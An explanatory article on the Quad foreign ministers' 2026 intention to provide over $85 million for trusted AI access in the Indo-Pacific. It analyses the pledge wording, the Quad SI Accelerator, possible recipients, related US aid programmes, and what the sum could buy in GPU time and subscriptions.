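# The Quad's $85 million pledge for access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific

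## The Quad and its meeting in Atlanta

On 31 October 2026 the foreign ministers of the United States, India, Japan and Australia, meeting in Atlanta as the Quad, said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific. Part of the money is to go through a new scheme, the Quad SI Accelerator, which the leaders of the four countries endorsed in Manila on 17 November. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", a US government term that the other three governments take to mean AI.

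The ministers made the pledge in a joint press release on economic prosperity and economic security, called the Atlanta statement here. *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) goes through it item by item. The leaders' text, the Manila statement, is available as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026). Both texts are hard to understand without knowing something about what the Quad is and how it spends money.

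### A grouping without a treaty or a budget

The Quad is a diplomatic grouping of four governments. They first worked together after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, and disaster relief was the original basis of their cooperation, according to *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* by Dhruva Jaishankar, who heads ORF America, a think tank in Washington. The grouping lapsed a few years later, and the four governments revived it in 2017. Their leaders began holding formal summits in 2021, when Joe Biden was US president, according to *Rubio hosts meeting of Indo-Pacific Quad, wraps up G20 gathering* (Shalal, 2026).

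Together the members have nearly 2 billion people and about a third of the world's GDP. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, gave those figures to reporters in May, according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026). The Indo-Pacific, the region the members say they want to help, is much larger. It includes the countries around the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific, and the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, says it has more than half of the world's population and roughly 60 percent of global GDP.

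The Quad has no founding treaty and no common budget. Its ministers or leaders meet and agree on a text, which is a political promise without legal force. Each government then pays for its own part of the work through its own agencies, and the work carries the Quad's name.

The ports of Fiji are an example. In the Atlanta statement, the ministers said they were working with Fiji to modernise Suva, Lautoka and Rokobili. In practice, Jha reported, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, is supporting a framework for developing the ports, while Australia is studying whether a new transshipment port (where cargo is moved from one ship to another) would be feasible. Other projects are similar. India provided the coast guard ship on which officials from all four countries sailed from Chennai to Perth in September and October. Japan's defence ministry hosted a logistics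 exercise in September. In Manila, Australia alone widened its contribution to the Quad's undersea cable partnership to include electricity cables.

Any total the Quad announces is the sum of what its member governments plan to spend. Each contribution depends on that country's budget and officials, and the Quad has no treasury to make up the difference if a member pays late or pays less than planned.

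In May, the ministers set out four areas of work in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement*: maritime security and cross-border crime, the economy and its security, new technologies that the members consider critical, and disaster and emergency relief. According to the Stimson Center's analysts, Japan and Australia have long pushed for the Quad to take on more of a security role, while India, which guards its freedom from alliances, has long resisted. One result is that the Quad's joint statements do not name China, even where the complaint can hardly concern anyone else. China still said after the May meeting that it opposed "exclusive cliques".

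### The meetings of 2026

Before Manila, the four leaders had last met on 21 September 2024, when Biden hosted them and they issued *The Wilmington declaration* (2024). India was to host the next summit in 2025. President Donald Trump was due to attend late that year but cancelled, which Shalal attributes to trade friction and tariff disputes with New Delhi. Jaishankar also cites a quarrel between the two countries over Trump's dealings with Pakistan's military leaders. He says that US tensions with Japan and Australia over defence spending and nuclear submarine technology, and Trump's softer line on China, "have not helped".

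A Stimson Center contributor writing on the view from Australia thinks that people overstate Trump's role, because the Quad's limits come from differing national interests and existed before he returned to office. Those differences are a good explanation for why the four countries agree on so little that is binding. But they did not stop the leaders from meeting under Biden, so the tariff dispute looks like the more direct cause of the missed summit.

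Officials kept working in the meantime. The United States Studies Centre's *Meeting the moment* lists joint support after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, a first collaborative coast guard effort that June, and the launch of a critical minerals initiative in July. Still, by the spring of 2026 some openly doubted that the Quad had a future. Michael Shoebridge, an Australian analyst, called it "either dead or on life support". Four meetings then followed in six months.

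| Date in 2026 | Place | Who met | What they issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | New Delhi | Foreign ministers, for about 60 minutes | A joint statement, a factsheet, a statement on energy security and a framework on critical minerals |
| 22 July | Manila, beside the foreign ministers' meetings of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations | Foreign ministers, for about 60 minutes | A joint press release on cooperation with ASEAN |
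| 31 October | Atlanta, beside the meeting of G20 foreign ministers | Foreign ministers, for about 40 minutes | The Atlanta statement |
| 17 November | Manila, in the week of the ASEAN summit | Leaders | The Manila statement |

*日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, reports the lengths of the ministers' meetings as given by the Japanese foreign ministry. Forty minutes is not much time for an agenda that ran from North Korea to e-waste. Officials normally settle such texts before the ministers meet, and the meeting is mostly for releasing them.

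The ministers gave no date for a summit when they met in New Delhi. Jacob (2026), in *Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence*, pointed out that they gave none in Atlanta either. Reuters reported the same day, however, that plans for a summit in Manila were taking shape, and the leaders met 17 days later. Dasgupta (2026), in *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’*, noted that it was Trump's first Quad summit and the first for any of the leaders in more than two years. The ministers therefore announced the AI money while the four governments were preparing a summit and had reason to want something for the leaders to affirm. This may help to explain why they announced a figure before any list of projects, though it is not evidence that the pledge is hollow.

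### The rest of the Atlanta agenda

AI assistance was one of many items the ministers covered. They said they would start to look for chokepoints in the supply of advanced chips and AI hardware, where trouble at one supplier holds up everybody else, before these cause disruption. They would pick priority countries for cooperation on 5G and 6G mobile networks, including Open RAN, a way of building the radio part of a network so that an operator can mix equipment from different makers. They were advancing fast undersea cable routes with alternative connections in case one fails. They were also working to recover more critical minerals, the raw materials of batteries, magnets and electronics, from discarded devices and scrap, and the United States committed $10 million to recovery facilities in India and the ASEAN countries. Their statement also covered fuel reserves, online scam centres and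 shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The ministers expressed "grave concerns regarding economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions", and criticised non-market practices that lead to overcapacity. They did not name a country, but most readers would have understood them to mean China. Japan had been extremely critical of Beijing's limits on mineral exports, according to Shalal (2026), in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*. China, as a G20 member, was part of the larger meeting that Rubio chaired later that day.

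The AI pledge is somewhat surprising. After the New Delhi meeting in May, Jaishankar called technology the "comparatively underwhelming" part of the Quad's agenda, because the four governments approach it so differently. The United States treats technology as an international competition and wants little regulation. India cares more about getting technology into use, Japan about its own industrial strengths, and Australia about a few niches such as quantum technology. Jaishankar thought that Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals to which all four belong, had largely taken over the subject. Five months later the Quad pledged $85 million for its own AI scheme, more than eight times the $10 million for minerals recovery.

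### The AI stack

Chips, networks and cables also matter to the AI pledge because an AI service needs all of them. People usually call everything such a service needs the AI stack, and picture it as layers, each resting on the ones beneath. For example, a nurse in a district clinic might dictate notes about a patient, which the clinic wants AI to turn into a tidy written record.

The chips at the bottom are specialised processors that carry out the huge number of multiplications behind every answer. They sit in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Few clinics or health ministries own a data centre, so most use the cloud, which means renting time on somebody else's machines over the internet.

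A developer needs a vast amount of data, including text, sound and images, to train a model. The clinic also has its own data, such as patient files, a list of medicines and perhaps recordings in a local language that the developer's data hardly covered.

The model is the trained system, stored as a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the system turns speech or text into useful output. The application sits on top and is the only part the nurse sees. It is a program on a tablet, with a button to start recording and a form that fills itself in. Security applies to every layer, and includes who can log in, whether anyone can read the nurse's notes in transit, and whether someone has tampered with the model.

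A foreign donor could pay for this clinic's application and a week of staff training, and leave the underlying technology to a commercial supplier. It could also buy the health ministry a server, collect recordings in the local language so that the model makes fewer mistakes, or put money towards a data centre. All of these would count as widening access to AI, but they differ enormously in price and in what the country has left when the grant runs out.

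### Closed and open-weight models

Much also depends on the kind of model the clinic uses. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file of weights and sells use of the model. The nurse's notes go over the internet to a data centre, quite possibly in another country, where the model writes the record and sends it back. The clinic or the ministry pays a subscription or a fee that rises with use. The clinic needs no special hardware or staff who understand AI, and it gets improved versions of the model without doing anything. But the developer can raise the price, change how the model behaves, or stop serving the country, and its home government may be able to order it to stop. The tool also stops working if the cable to the island breaks.

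An open-weight model is a model whose weights anybody can download. The ministry copies the file onto its own server and runs the model there, so the notes can stay in the building. The tool keeps working when the international connection fails, and nobody abroad can switch off a copy already on the ministry's disks. Technicians can train the model further on the local language. But the ministry has to buy a machine with suitable chips, power it, and employ someone to keep the system running, secure and up to date. A small model will run on a good laptop, while the largest ones need several expensive processors working together.

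In practice the distinction is less clear, because cloud companies also run open-weight models for customers who have no server. A clinic that uses such a service is again sending its notes over the internet, though it can move to another company, or to its own machine, and keep the same model. Developers of open-weight models also commonly publish the weights but not the training data, so the ministry can test how the model behaves but cannot check what data it was trained on.

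## What the four governments promised

The ministers dealt with the AI money in one sentence in Atlanta. As Jha reported it, they stated an "intention to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance" to help the region get trusted technology, "including through" the Quad SI Accelerator. They did not settle whether the Quad would pay for the nurse's application, the health ministry's server or part of a data centre.

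The US State Department's Office of the Spokesman issued the text as a media note on behalf of all four ministers, according to the Targeted News Service, which redistributes government releases. 日本時事新聞 reported that Japan's foreign ministry also published the English text, with a provisional Japanese translation, and that the English version is the authentic one. The English wording is therefore what the four governments agreed on.

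### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The AI money was only an "intention to provide," which is weak wording even compared with other items in the same document. The ministers welcomed a US "commitment" of $10 million for minerals recycling, and they reported that Quad countries had already provided more than 2,000 fellowships for people who work on infrastructure.

This wording may not mean much, because lawyers who draft non-binding texts between governments usually prefer "intend" and "plan" to "agree" and "shall", so that nobody can later treat the text as a treaty. The Manila statement is full of such language, even for low-risk promises. The leaders wrote that a business forum "is scheduled to be held" in early 2027 and that they "plan to work together" on cybersecurity. Still, the drafters in Atlanta used a firmer word for the $10 million, perhaps because the United States could decide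 on that sum by itself, whereas four governments with separate budgets had to agree on the $85 million.

The Atlanta promise of "more than $85 million" sets a minimum, so $60 million of AI assistance would not fulfil it. Some other Quad figures are less firm. In May the same ministers said they intended to mobilise "up to $20 billion" in government and private money for critical minerals, according to the Inquirer's *Quad nations to work on stable energy, critical minerals*. Almost any amount would satisfy that wording.

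Officials may well have reached $85 million by adding up what the governments had offered, some of it in yen, rupees or Australian dollars, and rounding down. Ministers who wanted an impressive target would more naturally have picked a round number like $100 million. If so, each government's share is written down somewhere. The ministers did not say over what period the money would be spent. Over five years, it would come to $17 million a year for the whole region.

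"Technical assistance" means providing expertise, such as an adviser who helps a ministry write its rules for buying AI, an engineer who sets up a system, a training course, or a feasibility study. Donors often pay their own nationals or firms to do this work, so the recipient country gets a service and may never handle any money.

"Financial assistance" can mean a grant, which the recipient keeps, a loan, or a guarantee, where the donor promises to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. In their minerals framework of May (*日本、米国、豪州及びインドによる日米豪印重要鉱物イニシアティブ枠組み*, available in Japanese from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the four governments named grants, loans, guarantees, insurance and equity stakes as possible tools. They did not specify the tools for AI. A donor could announce either a $5 million grant or a $5 million loan to a health ministry for servers as $5 million of assistance.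 The ministry would keep the full value of the grant, but it would have to repay the loan and would gain only easier terms than a bank would have offered.

The phrase "including through" means that the Accelerator is one route for the money among others. The Japanese report uses the equivalent of "through the Accelerator and other means". EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026) also treats the $85 million as the total for a wider plan, and reports that the ministers set no separate budget for the Accelerator, so its share could be $5 million or $80 million. The rest would presumably go through the agencies that already run each country's aid.

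Some headlines were firmer than the text. Deccan Chronicle's *Quad Pledges $85 Million for AI Access, Boosts Critical Minerals Cooperation* (2026) and Nippon.com's *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026) both used "pledge", a fair word for a public promise of money, but omitted "more than". The Spanish headline of ABC Color's *EE.UU., Australia, India y Japón acuerdan invertir en desarrollo de IA* (2026) went further, describing an agreement by the four countries to invest. The article itself, from the news agency EFE, begins more carefully with the ministers' intention to provide the sum jointly. The summary of EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026) used "intention to provide" for the AI money and "pledge" for the American $10 million.

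### From an intention to a payment

Public money passes through several stages before a clinic or company can use it. The names of these stages differ between countries, and those below are close to American usage.

| Stage | What happens | Where the AI money stands |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | A government says that it plans to pay | The ministers reached this stage on 31 October |
| Commitment | A particular government promises a particular sum for a particular purpose | The joint statements do not give any donor's share |
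| Appropriation | A legislature passes a law that lets the government spend | Unclear, because donors may plan to use budgets that already exist |
| Obligation | An agency signs a contract or grant and so owes the money | The ministers and leaders announced no contract or grant |
| Disbursement | The agency pays | The ministers and leaders announced no payment |

The Atlanta statement is evidence only of the first stage. The second needs care because diplomats call almost any firm-sounding promise a "commitment". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the standard aid statistics, counts a commitment only when the donor has put it in writing and has the funds to back it. The $10 million for minerals recycling may be a commitment only in the diplomats' looser sense.

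The stages do not always come in the order of the table. In one unrelated American award, for example, the law came about four years before the letter of intent. PsiQuantum, which is building quantum computers, announced a $100 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce on 21 May 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *PsiQuantum Signs $100 Million Letter of Intent* (2026). On 8 September the department announced that it had signed the final award, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with PsiQuantum* (2026). The money came under the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in 2022.

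The two sides took about three and a half months to go from the letter to a signed award. Even then, the award was for "up to" $100 million. This was a fairly easy case, with one payer, one recipient and a known purpose. The Quad has four possible payers and has not named a recipient.

The American share of the Quad money could also come from funds that Congress has already approved. Congress approves much of the foreign aid budget in broad accounts, and the State Department then works out the details. A US appropriations law is therefore unlikely to include a line for the Quad SI Accelerator, and the absence of one would not show that the promise was empty.

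### New money or old money

For a recipient, money is new if the donor would not otherwise have spent it on the same thing. In May, the ministers said that the $20 billion for minerals would come "through new and existing efforts", which made clear that some of the total was already under way. The sentence about AI does not indicate whether the $85 million is new money, existing money or both.

Suppose Japan had already budgeted $20 million for digital training in Southeast Asia. If it put the Quad's name on that programme, the announced total would rise by $20 million, but no more people would be trained. Listing their programmes together might still help the four countries' aid agencies notice that they are all offering the same course to the same ministry. However, this would widen access to AI far less than $20 million of new spending would.

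There is no evidence that any of the four governments has done this, but the question does arise with one Australian package. On 16 November, the day before the leaders met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a digital cooperation package at the ASEAN summit. Australia was trying to promote its AI safety standards in Southeast Asia, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). The package overlaps with the Quad pledge in both region and subject. Australia could count it towards the $85 million or treat it as additional, and the leaders did not mention it in the Manila statement.

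### The Quad SI Accelerator

The ministers announced the Accelerator in Atlanta, and the leaders described its tasks in one sentence in Manila. According to the copy of the text published by the Prime Minister of Australia, the Accelerator "is intended to coordinate and fund efforts" that support access to trusted AI, deployment and technical assistance across the Indo-Pacific.

Access to AI is different from deployment. A clinic has access once it can get hold of a model, for instance through a subscription or its own server. Deployment is the slower work of getting the model into daily use, which means connecting it to patient files, checking its mistakes and persuading nurses to use it. A scheme could therefore pay for thousands of subscriptions that clinics rarely use.

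Funding projects also takes more than coordinating them. Officials from the four countries can coordinate with little more than regular meetings and a shared list of projects, so that they don't all pay for training on an island that also needs a server. Funding requires somebody to hold money, choose between proposals, sign agreements and check the accounts afterwards, which the Quad cannot easily do itself because it has no treasury.

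The leaders did not mention a legal form for the Accelerator, which could be set up in a few ways. Each government could run its own projects under the Accelerator's name. One government's aid agency could manage a common fund that the other three pay into. Or the four could place the money with an existing institution that manages funds for groups of donors, such as the Asian Development Bank. The first arrangement seems the most likely, because it is the quickest to set up and the closest to how the Quad already works on ports in Fiji. Under that arrangement, the Accelerator would be little more than a shared name and some meetings.

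In business, an accelerator is usually a programme that takes in young companies for a few months and gives them a little money, advice and introductions to investors. The leaders wrote nothing about young companies, so it is hard to tell from the name what their accelerator would do. They also named no director, office, staff or budget, and gave no opening date.

For possible applicants, the most awkward gap in the Manila statement is that it describes no application process. A Pacific health ministry that wanted help with its clinic records could not learn from it whom to contact, whether hospitals, universities and companies can apply as well as governments, or whether the donors will choose projects themselves. If each donor runs its own program, the ministry might have to approach four embassies with four sets of rules. A common fund would probably need only one form, but the donors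 would have to agree on the rules first, which could take a long time.

### The leaders' text and Trump's remarks

The leaders mentioned AI twice in the Manila statement. In the opening paragraph, they included "investments in and deployment of trusted" AI among the ways they were driving growth. Further down, they affirmed "the importance of" the Accelerator and said their foreign ministers had announced it. This wording is fairly mild compared with that for two other items in the same list, where the leaders announced the business forum and said they were "proud to welcome" a maritime surveillance scheme.

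The leaders did not repeat the $85 million figure in their Manila statement. That statement contains no sums of money for anything, and the leaders already had a text from their ministers that was less than three weeks old, so the omission does not mean they had dropped the pledge. They did endorse the Accelerator in writing, but the figure still comes from the Atlanta statement.

Trump said at the summit that the group was launching an AI accelerator and spending more than $85 million to expand access to trusted AI, according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com. Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026) called the sum "funding", and EconoTimes called it a "funding commitment". All three paraphrased Trump, so it is not certain which word he used.

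"Spending" belongs to the last stage in the table, and the ministers had only reached the first. Seventeen days is very little time for four governments to choose recipients, sign agreements and start paying. The simpler explanation for the remark is that politicians often talk about planned money as if they were already spending it. The remark could also be literally true if the total included programmes already running, in which case some of the money would not be new.

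A spoken remark by one leader does not change what the other three agreed to in writing. It may still have some practical effect, since Trump has claimed the figure in public, which gives American officials a reason to find their part of it. Trump also said he wanted the technology's future to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests", a motive absent from the Manila statement. The other leaders' reported remarks were more general. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, for example, spoke of providing "trusted solutions" for the region.

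### What each government will pay

Jha reported that the ministers did not say how much each government would contribute or how they would distribute the assistance. Neither joint statement specifies the United States' share. The day after the Manila summit, EconoTimes reported that the plan had no country allocations, project list or delivery schedule.

It is unclear whether all four governments will contribute cash. The ministers expressed the intention together, but technical assistance counts towards the total, so a government could meet its share by sending experts or hosting trainees. India, for instance, could offer places at its own institutes. Nippon.com's headline put Japan first and the one from Jha's Indian news agency put India first, but the order reflects their readers and does not show who is paying.

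Quad governments have been more precise before about who was paying and how many countries a pledge covered. In 2024 the United States alone pledged over $84.5 million, almost the same as the AI figure, for health work with fourteen countries, according to a Quad fact sheet on the website of the Prime Minister of India. The $10 million for minerals recycling also has a named donor. So the Quad has no general rule against publishing each government's share. The four governments may not have finished dividing up the AI money, or one of them may be paying so much of it that the others would rather not show the split.

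Each country's share of the pledge is more likely to appear in national budgets than to come out of another Quad meeting. The ministers spoke in October, when the American financial year begins. The Australian year begins in July, and the Indian and Japanese years begin in April. Any Indian or Japanese money that is not already in this year's budget may have to wait until April 2027, unless those governments pass a supplementary budget.

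US agencies generally have to notify congressional committees at least 15 days before they obligate foreign aid for a programme they have not already explained to Congress. The notice normally gives an amount and a purpose, but it is not always public. Australia publishes its aid spending in annual budget papers, and India's budget lists aid by country. Japan's foreign ministry usually announces larger grants and loans individually, when it exchanges diplomatic notes with the recipient government. None of these documents has to mention the Quad, so it may be hard to match a payment to the promise made in Atlanta.

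## Which countries and projects could receive the money

The Atlanta and Manila statements did not specify who would receive the AI money, for which projects or when. As of 5 December 2026, none of the four governments appears to have provided these details. When India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, briefed reporters after the Manila summit, he said the results were about "delivering tangible public goods" and talked about maritime surveillance, undersea energy cables, cyber security and the business forum, according to IANS's *Outcomes of Manila summit demonstrate breadth of Quad agenda* (2026). He is not reported to have mentioned any recipient of AI assistance.

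Two other meetings could lead to an AI deal. The four countries' export credit agencies, which provide loans or insurance to help foreign customers buy their countries' goods, were due to meet in Tokyo on 18 November, 日本時事新聞 reported. Modi has offered to host the business forum in the first quarter of 2027. However, a loan for data centre equipment would be of little use to a clinic that needs a grant.

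### Where the Indo-Pacific begins and ends

When the Quad gives aid, "Indo-Pacific" means roughly Southeast Asia, the Pacific islands, South Asia and the Indian Ocean. For example, the fellowships for infrastructure workers went to people in the first three areas, according to Jha. In Manila, the leaders also welcomed new cable projects in the Indian Ocean, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Australia.

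The edges of the region are less clear. American officials usually end it at India's western border, while Japan extends it to the coast of East Africa. Mauritius and the Seychelles could therefore reasonably ask for help, but Kenya might have a weaker case. Pakistan is in South Asia, but India would be very unlikely to agree to a Quad project there.

Southeast Asia seems the most likely recipient of at least some of the money. A separate document from July, the Australian Foreign Minister's *Joint Press Release on Cooperation with ASEAN by the Quad Foreign Ministers* (2026), lists critical and emerging technologies among the priorities the Quad ministers share with ASEAN members, but it contains no funding pledge. The Quad may give a better clue when it picks its priority countries for 5G and for AI-enabled radio networks, in which AI software helps run mobile masts, because officials might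 well start their AI work in countries where they already have a telecoms project.

### India as donor and recipient

India could both contribute to the pledge and receive money from it. It already stands to gain from the American $10 million for minerals recycling, part of which is for facilities in India. It is also one of seven priority countries in the US State Department's *Artificial Intelligence for American Competitiveness and Economic Security (AI-ACES) in South Asia*, a call for applications that closed on 2 August 2026. The others are Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Applicants had to choose at least three of the seven, so the winning project might not include India.

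The usual aid rules would allow India to receive some of the money. Its income per head is low enough for the OECD to count help to it as aid, and Japan has lent it large sums for projects such as the Delhi metro. But the Indian government prefers to be seen as a provider of aid. It has generally turned down disaster aid from foreign governments since the 2004 tsunami, though it made an exception during the Covid wave of 2021. It might more readily accept American money for AI in an Indian electricity company if the Quad called the arrangement a partnership.

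India has more than 1.4 billion people and could use the whole $85 million without much visible effect, so smaller countries have a reason to care which countries can receive the money.

### Access, deployment and technical assistance

The leaders did not define the three things the Accelerator is to support. The projects below are invented examples of what each could mean.

To widen access, a donor could buy computing time for a university in Sri Lanka whose researchers want to improve how an open-weight model handles spoken Sinhala. The university would get an account with a cloud company and a fixed number of hours on the company's processors. When the hours ran out, the researchers would keep the model they had trained but could not train another until somebody paid for more time.

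A deployment project could be a translation service for nurses and patients in Vanuatu, which has more than 100 languages. Somebody would have to record speakers of each language, have bilingual nurses check the translations, and decide when staff must call a human interpreter instead, such as before an operation. The nurses would also need someone to contact when the service stopped working. Most of this takes people's time, and some of it would continue for as long as the service ran.

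Technical assistance could include a course for officials who buy AI for a government. They could learn what to ask a supplier, such as where it will store citizens' data, what it will charge after the first year, and how the government can get its data out if it changes supplier. They could also learn to test a product on their own documents before signing a contract. Such a course is cheap and could prevent some expensive mistakes, but the teachers may favour certain suppliers. For instance, the US State Department wants AI-ACES training to produce people skilled in buying "secure U.S.-origin AI technology".

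One project can belong to two of these categories. If Australia sent an engineer to install Vanuatu's translation service, it would be both giving technical assistance and deploying AI. A list of projects would therefore be more informative than a breakdown of the $85 million by category.

### The AI aid that already exists

The American programmes are a good guide to how such aid works in practice, because the State Department publishes the terms when it invites organisations to compete for money. These calls for applications do not show who won or whether the department has paid anyone.

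AI-ACES offers a single award of $2 million to $5 million for up to three years. The winner must put American AI into the critical infrastructure and important industries of at least three South Asian countries. It must also train and certify at least 100 small and medium-sized companies to set up American AI for governments and infrastructure operators. The full $5 million, split equally among three countries over three years, would give each about $560,000 a year. The planned start date was 30 September, the last day of the American financial year, when agencies often hurry to sign agreements before their money expires.

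HigherGov's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption*, a commercial website's copy of a State Department notice from March 2026, describes another programme, which would make one award of $4 million over three years. The recipient would help governments write national AI strategies in line with American approaches, advise them on regulation, and train local experts. The programme is worldwide, but the department prefers applicants with experience in Southeast Asia and the Pacific islands. The department also intends the programme to oppose "burdensome regulations", so a government that wanted strict AI laws would get advice from people hired to argue against them.

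The largest programme for AI projects of this kind is connected to Pax Silica, the coalition on supply chains. The US State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants gives the total as $50 million. The first phase is a pilot in Panama, and the second is to add other coalition members and countries that the department hopes to bring in. Applicants had to suggest countries for the second phase and explain their choices, but the department will decide only after the pilot has succeeded. It therefore invited bids before it knew where much of the money would go. The Quad's lack of a list of recipients looks fairly normal for this stage, although the State Department had at least chosen a first country.

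The Edge AI Package is much bigger and mostly concerns phones. In February 2026 the State Department offered up to $200 million to phone makers and mobile operators that supply cheap, powerful handsets in some Indo-Pacific countries, according to The Star's *Washington offers US$200 million to boost the American smartphone industry in Indo-Pacific* (2026). The phones should run on "trusted" American operating systems, such as Android or iOS. MeriTalk reported that the department was then asking companies for statements of interest, which is an early step. On a much smaller scale, the US Mission to ASEAN is inviting bids, in a notice titled *Y-AI*, to run a workshop on American AI technology for up to 80 young Southeast Asian leaders in February 2027.

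In most of these programmes, one organisation gets the money and another gets the help. Only American organisations could apply for the $4 million and $50 million programmes. AI-ACES was also open to foreign non-profits, public bodies and international organisations. A health ministry in Nepal might therefore be called the "recipient" of a project in a press release even though a consultancy in Virginia received the payments.

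The other three governments have their own channels. Australia has the digital cooperation package that Albanese announced for Southeast Asia in November. Japan's aid agency, JICA, gives grants and loans, sends experts abroad and trains foreign officials. India trains officials from other developing countries mainly through the Indian Technical and Economic Cooperation programme, which brings them to Indian institutes for courses, including some on AI. JICA and the Indian programme cover many subjects besides AI, so even a published total for either would reveal little about its AI spending. India could easily contribute to the Quad total by adding places on its courses, because the institutes and the application process already exist.

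### What could count towards the $85 million

No government has said that any of these programmes is part of the Quad pledge, so the last column of the table is inference based on each programme's region, purpose and size.

| American programme | Sum | Could it count? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ACES | Up to $5 million | Yes, by region and purpose, but Pakistan is one of its priority countries |
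| Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption | $4 million | Yes, for work in Southeast Asia and the Pacific islands |
| Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project | $50 million | Only the second phase, because Panama is outside the region |
| Edge AI Package | Up to $200 million | Only in part, because the whole is more than twice the Quad's figure |

The first three programmes total $59 million, about 69 percent of the Quad's $85 million pledge. Even excluding Panama's share, the United States could in principle supply much of the pledge with money it had offered before the Atlanta meeting.

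The Pax Silica project is perhaps the most likely large component of the pledge. The ministers praised Pax Silica in the passage of the Atlanta statement that promised the AI money, and the State Department can still choose Indo-Pacific countries for the second phase. AI-ACES is a worse fit politically. The State Department describes it as "directly countering Chinese technological influence in the region", while Rubio, who runs the department, told reporters in Atlanta that the Quad "is not an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition", according to *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access*. India might not want to be associated with countering China. The United States could still include the programme in its own share without asking the other three to endorse its aims.

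The $85 million may also include Australia's November package, because Australian officials had probably planned it by the time the ministers settled on the figure, but this too is a guess.

### How an outsider could trace the money

EconoTimes noted that the Atlanta statement gave no funding source for the AI total. A useful project announcement would fill that gap along with several others. For example, Japan could announce that JICA will give Vanuatu's health ministry a grant of 400 million yen from its 2027 budget, as part of the Quad's $85 million, for a translation service that a named company will install in 12 clinics by June 2028. (Japan has announced no such thing.)

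Each part of that sentence helps somebody check it. A journalist in Vanuatu could ask the ministry whether it had received the grant, and visit the clinics in July 2028. The budget year helps show whether Japan had planned the spending before the pledge, and the company's name shows who gets paid. If Australia also contributed, the two governments would need to state their shares separately. Otherwise, both might announce the full cost and count the same clinics twice.

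Governments are most likely to leave the words "as part of the Quad's $85 million" out of the announcement. Without them, an outsider could confirm that the clinics had their service but could not count the grant toward the Quad's total. The announcement should also make clear whether the money went through the Accelerator or through JICA's ordinary work.

American notices already contain some of this information. The US State Department's notice for AI-ACES gives a reference number, the size and length of the award, and the source of the money (Economic Support Funds from the 2024 and 2025 budgets). The winner and the organisations it passes money to need unique government identifiers, which outsiders can use to look up payments in the federal spending database. The notice cannot name the winner, and it does not divide the money between countries.

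The US State Department's official online listing for the *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) shows expected funding of $0, but also three expected awards and a maximum award of $50 million. Somebody probably left the funding field blank. Anyone adding up American AI aid from such listings would miss the $50 million.

The four governments do not share a numbering system for aid projects, and India, unlike the other three, does not report its aid to the OECD. The Accelerator could solve much of this by keeping a public spreadsheet with one row for each project. The spreadsheet would not require a common fund or a new institution.

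## What $85 million can buy, and how earlier Quad projects fared

At October 2026 prices, $85 million would rent about 3,500 good AI chips for a year, buy roughly 350,000 people an AI assistant for a year, or pay for perhaps 22,000 places on training courses. Each figure assumes the whole sum is spent on one thing, though the four governments will probably buy a mixture.

### Chips, subscriptions and courses

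Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the GPU-hour, which means the use of one processor for one hour. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. In mid-October customers were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour for it, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price:

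- $85,000,000 ÷ $2.74 = about 31 million GPU-hours
- 31 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 3,540 chips, running day and night for a year

At the advertised price, the number falls to about 2,750 chips. Newer chips do more work in an hour but cost more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median listed price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation in November, which would reduce the number to 1,780. The same median was $2.12 in October 2024. Some of that rise may come from changes in which chips are on offer, but a donor that takes two years to sign a contract can't count on prices falling in the meantime.

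By the standards of the AI industry, 3,540 chips is a small number. Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single site in Memphis in 2024. So the Quad could not train a leading model from scratch with this money. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper. Suppose the Sri Lankan university that wants a model to handle spoken Sinhala needs 64 chips for a week. That would cost 64 chips × 168 hours × $2.74 per chip-hour, or about $29,500. At that price, $85 million would cover nearly 2,900 such projects.

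At $20 a month, a common price for an individual plan, a subscription costs $240 a year, so $85 million would buy about 354,000 person-years of use. A government buying in bulk might pay less. It might also pay for something people could get free, since AI companies sometimes give away their cheaper plans to win customers, as OpenAI did in India from November 2025.

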